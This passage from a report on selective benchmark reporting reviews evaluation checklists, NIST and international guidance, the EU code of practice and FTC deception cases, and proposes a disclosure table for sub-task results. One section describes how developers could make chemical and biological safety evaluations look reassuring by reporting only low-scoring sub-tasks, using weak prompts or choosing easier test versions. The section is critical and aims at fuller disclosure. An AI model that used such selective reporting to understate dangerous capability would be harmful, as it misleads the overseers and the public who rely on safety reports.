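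*REFORMS* (2023) is a voluntary 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning to answer scientific questions. It includes items on why researchers excluded data and whether they compared their model with suitable baselines. It would apply to a legal scholar who uses a model to classify thousands of court decisions, but not to a company that announces a LegalBench score.

Software engineering has guidance that deals more directly with the choice of tests. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) says that reviewers should expect authors to justify their metrics, benchmarks and baselines, and should usually request a revision if information about baselines or metrics is missing. It also warns that a benchmark's popularity doesn't make it suitable for a particular study. A law journal that required authors to justify their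 benchmarks in this way could make them explain why they used only part of a suite, though they might still write that explanation after seeing the results.

### Rules for benchmark makers

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark and scored 24 benchmarks against them. One criterion is whether the makers state how well random guessing would do:

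| Points | What the benchmark's makers provide |
|---|---|
| 15 | The random score for every task |
| 10 | The random score for some tasks |
| 5 | A mention of random performance, without numbers |
| 0 | No random score and no explanation of why it doesn't apply |

To get full marks under Reuel and colleagues' criteria, the makers of a suite like LegalBench would have to publish a chance level for each of its 162 sub-tasks. Readers then wouldn't have to work these out from the answer formats. The criteria don't include the majority baseline.

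A benchmark can also score 0 on this criterion and still do well overall, because random performance is only one of 14 design criteria. Reuel and colleagues treat an average of 10 points as reasonably good, and a benchmark with full marks on the other 13 criteria would average 13.9.

*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and provides a checklist for benchmark makers. It makes eight recommendations, including defining the ability being tested, using a representative set of questions and comparing models with statistical methods. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests in their comparisons, and roughly half tested abstract qualities, such as reasoning, without a clear and uncontested definition. If a suite's makers haven't defined "legal reasoning", an author can drop a fifth of its sub-tasks and still claim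 that the rest measure it.

Neither set of recommendations is binding, and both are written for people who build benchmarks. A developer who runs someone else's suite and publishes a filtered average hasn't broken either.

### Official guidance on running evaluations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, for those who run benchmark tests. NIST released the first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

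A group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU was still citing that first draft in July 2026, when it published its own guide for independent evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guide is also voluntary. Several of its recommendations would make cherry-picking harder:

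- Evaluators decide what they are measuring before they run anything, and acknowledge which aspects they have excluded.
- If an ability has several components, they measure each one separately.
- They adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another.
- They record which settings they tried and discarded, and keep full logs.

Keeping logs does not mean publishing them, and the records of discarded settings mostly concern prompts. The network also notes that benchmarks are not useful for comparing models if they are too easy or too hard. That is a sound reason to avoid a whole benchmark in advance, but an author could misuse it to justify dropping chance-level sub-tasks afterwards.

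The advice on splitting questions works poorly for short sub-tasks. The network suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. On a LegalBench sub-task with 50 questions, that leaves 10 to 15 for the final score. A model would need to get 9 out of 10 right, or 12 out of 15, to beat a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

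The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to being binding. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is not a product of flawed methods), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. A filtered average presented as a full-suite score would arguably lack both internal and external validity.

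Developers who sign the code must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents developers from showing only flattering examples, but it wouldn't reveal a missing sub-task. The code also sets no rule on chance levels. The chapter covers severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary legal benchmark.

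### Consumer-protection law

US law prohibits deceptive advertising, including leaving out facts that would matter to a reasonable customer. The Federal Trade Commission has applied this rule to legal AI. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The final order, issued in 2025, bars it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

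That case was about a lack of testing. A 2025 case against Workado is closer to the practice of testing widely and publishing only the best results. The company advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was built for academic writing and that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text. In effect, the FTC objected to advertising a tool for all kinds of text when it worked well on only one.

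The same reasoning could apply to a company that advertised "70.6% on legal tasks" without mentioning that it had dropped the tasks its model failed. The FTC would have to show that customers were likely to take the figure as covering legal work in general, and that the difference mattered to them. Neither case involved an average over selected sub-tasks, so it is uncertain how far the law reaches. A footnote disclosing the selection would probably make a case harder to bring, unless few customers were likely to notice it.

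### When a low score is the welcome one

Developers also test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A low score on these tests suggests that the model is safe to release, so developers have an incentive to leave out the sub-tasks on which it does well, rather than those on which it does badly.

If the 162 sub-tasks in the earlier examples tested dangerous knowledge instead of law, the mixed model would still average 65.7% across all of them. If its developer reported only the sub-tasks on which the model scored 50% or below, the average would fall to 46.3%, over about 32 sub-tasks. Of this 19.4-point fall, 15.7 points are a composition effect. The other 3.7 points are the winner's curse in reverse, because the selection now favours sub-tasks on which the model was unlucky.

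ProtocolQA is a set of questions about errors in laboratory procedures. It is part of LAB-Bench, a suite that measures how useful models are for biology research. A developer might welcome a high ProtocolQA score in a product announcement but a low one in a safety report.

Weak prompts can also produce a falsely reassuring score. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, on easy science questions, most with four options. It scored 72.4% with one common prompt format and 26.5%, about chance, with another that it failed to follow. In a safety test, the second format would have made the model look harmless. Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying prompts until one works, so in safety tests the highest score over several prompts is often more informative than the average.

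Even an average over every sub-task in a dangerous-knowledge suite can mislead, since a person building a weapon may need help with only one step. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk. For such a suite, that would mean reporting the sub-tasks on which the model did best.

### How safety reports compare with a standard

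McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a voluntary list of 28 criteria. Under these criteria, developers should state the number of questions, how they scored the answers, which prompts and tools they used, and how people performed on the same test. They should also say in advance what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. If they depart from a benchmark's standard method, for example by changing the set of questions, they should say so.

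That last item would cover a developer who reported half of a benchmark under its usual name. But the standard has no item on tests that a developer ran and didn't report. It also treats human performance as a better comparison than chance, which makes sense for safety because a model that matches an expert could offer real help, while beating random guessing is a low bar.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three developers' reports against STREAM's criteria: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025. The comparison used 23 of the 28 criteria because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

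At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, full details of how the developer had prompted the model, or specific results that would have changed its conclusion. Individual tests did worse than these totals suggest:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met, on its best-documented test |
|---|---|
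| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three reports came out before STREAM, so these figures measure how far existing practice was from the standard, not whether developers followed it. Three reports are also a small sample, and reporting may have changed since. The ratings involved judgement, though the researchers discussed each one and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The researchers examined only what the reports contained, so they couldn't detect tests that a developer had left out.

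LAB-Bench has eight sub-tasks. OpenAI's report used one, with a changed answer format that it explained clearly, while Google DeepMind's used three and Anthropic's used four. Nothing suggests that any of the companies chose sub-tasks based on results, and some, such as searching the scientific literature, may be less relevant to weapons. But the three reports use the name "LAB-Bench" for three different tests.

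One of the case studies shows how the choice of test version can hide progress. OpenAI used an early version of a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. Still, the results on the easier version reassuringly suggested that o3 was no more capable at virology than o1.

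Leaving out a baseline can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. But the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model.

### A study that lists what it left out

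Kumar and Saminathan (2026), in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, show that a small table is enough for good disclosure. They tested four routers (programs that decide which AI model should handle a request) on samples from four benchmarks. The table below condenses theirs.

| Benchmark | Eligible tasks | Tasks used | How they chose them | What they excluded first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 36,497 | 60 | At random, with a fixed seed | Nothing |
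| BFCL v4 | 550 | 30 | At random, with a fixed seed | Several categories, including multi-turn tasks |
| τ²-bench | 114 | 100 | First 100 in the file | Everything except Retail |
| WebArena | 367 of 812 | 100 | First 100 in the pool | Tasks on several websites, or on sites they didn't host |

They dropped no tasks after selecting them. When a provider rejected a request's format, they counted the task as failed instead of removing it. They also warn that the first 100 tasks in a file may not represent the whole benchmark, so their results for τ²-bench and WebArena apply only to the tasks they used.

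The one gap in the disclosure is that readers can't tell from the table how much of τ²-bench or BFCL is missing. The table lists 114 as the full size of τ²-bench, but that is only the number of Retail tasks. For BFCL, it lists only the size of the categories covered.

The study also shows why scores should be reported with a simple baseline. The router with the best average rank sent nearly every request to the same mid-priced model. Always using that model gave the same success rate on three benchmarks and a rate 0.3 points lower on the fourth. This fixed rule is the equivalent of the majority baseline in a classification test. Without it, readers might have credited the router with choosing well.

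### A model disclosure for a legal suite

These sources supply most of what a reader needs to judge a score from selected sub-tasks. The example below is for the mixed model, with an invented date and an imaginary legal suite of 162 sub-tasks, each with 100 two-choice questions whose correct answers are evenly split.

| Item | Example | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-tasks available, run and reported | 162 available, 162 run, 130 in the selected average; the other 32 listed by name | Kumar and Saminathan |
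| Selection rule and its date | Scores above 50%; set on 12 May 2026, after seeing the results | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, on planning before testing |
| Chance level | 50% on every sub-task | Reuel and colleagues |
| Majority baseline | 50% on every sub-task | None |
| Full-suite score | 65.7% | None |
| Selected score | 70.6%; a random guesser would get 54.3% under the same rule | None |
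| Prompts and settings | One prompt per sub-task, published in full; no others tried | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Missing or malformed answers | Counted as wrong | Kumar and Saminathan |
| Per-task results | A file with the score, metric, number of questions and both baselines for all 162 sub-tasks | None for unreported sub-tasks |

A real suite would need more detail, because sub-tasks differ in metric and chance level. Authors should also disclose whether the average gives equal weight to sub-tasks or to questions. Biderman and colleagues note that this choice changes MMLU scores by several percentage points and that authors often don't report it.

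The full-suite score is the most important figure to report. Readers can compare it with the selected score to see the total effect of the selection, even if they know nothing about the winner's curse. The full-suite score should appear wherever the selected score does, including in the headline table of an announcement, because many readers never reach the footnotes. A developer that hasn't run the whole suite should say so and state how many sub-tasks it ran.

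### What fuller disclosure would cost

Preregistration means publicly recording a plan before running an experiment. For a legal suite, the plan would name the sub-tasks, metrics, baselines and any rule for leaving results out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. In its version, evaluators write, review and approve their experiments and draft reports before setting up the model for testing.

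Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, recommend preregistration to AI researchers because it helped psychologists deal with selective reporting. They cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting. They acknowledge the objection that much computational research is exploratory and its course is hard to predict. Researchers can still explore freely if they clearly separate that work from the tests meant to confirm a result.

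Preregistration is easier to abuse with public benchmarks than with psychology experiments, which produce no data until they are run. A developer can run LegalBench privately and then "preregister" the sub-tasks on which its model did well. Preregistration is more credible when an independent evaluator writes the plan before getting access to the model, or when the test questions are private.

It also doesn't remove the composition effect. A developer that knows its previous model's weaknesses can honestly register a list that avoids them.

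Publishing every sub-task's score deals with both effects, because readers can calculate the full average themselves. A developer that has already run the suite only needs to release one file with 162 rows. The scores reveal no test questions, so publishing them can't put the answers into future models' training data. The main obstacle may be that the developer has to show where its model is weak.

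Publishing the model's answer to every question makes scoring errors easier to find, but the answers could leak into training data, and in weapons-related tests they could be dangerous. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with sensitive parts removed. Developers could show confidential details of their method to an independent third party, who would publicly confirm that the method was sound.

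Outside researchers, who pay for each request, can save money by using fewer questions from every sub-task. Fifty questions from each LegalBench sub-task would be about 9% of the suite. For the mixed model, the overall average from this sample would typically be off by only half a point, compared with about three points from running 15 randomly chosen sub-tasks in full. Scores on individual sub-tasks would be noisier and would show only roughly which ones the model can do.

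Releasing per-task results is therefore the better default, and preregistration is most worth the effort when someone wants to claim that a particular result is statistically significant. Asking researchers to do these things may not be enough. Before downloading the UCR archive, researchers had to promise to test on all of it, and some didn't. Rewards may work better. Bell and Kampman describe a psychology journal where the share of papers with open data rose from 3% to 39% after it began giving them badges. Leaderboards and conferences could go further by refusing to list a score under a suite's name unless it comes with results for every sub-task.
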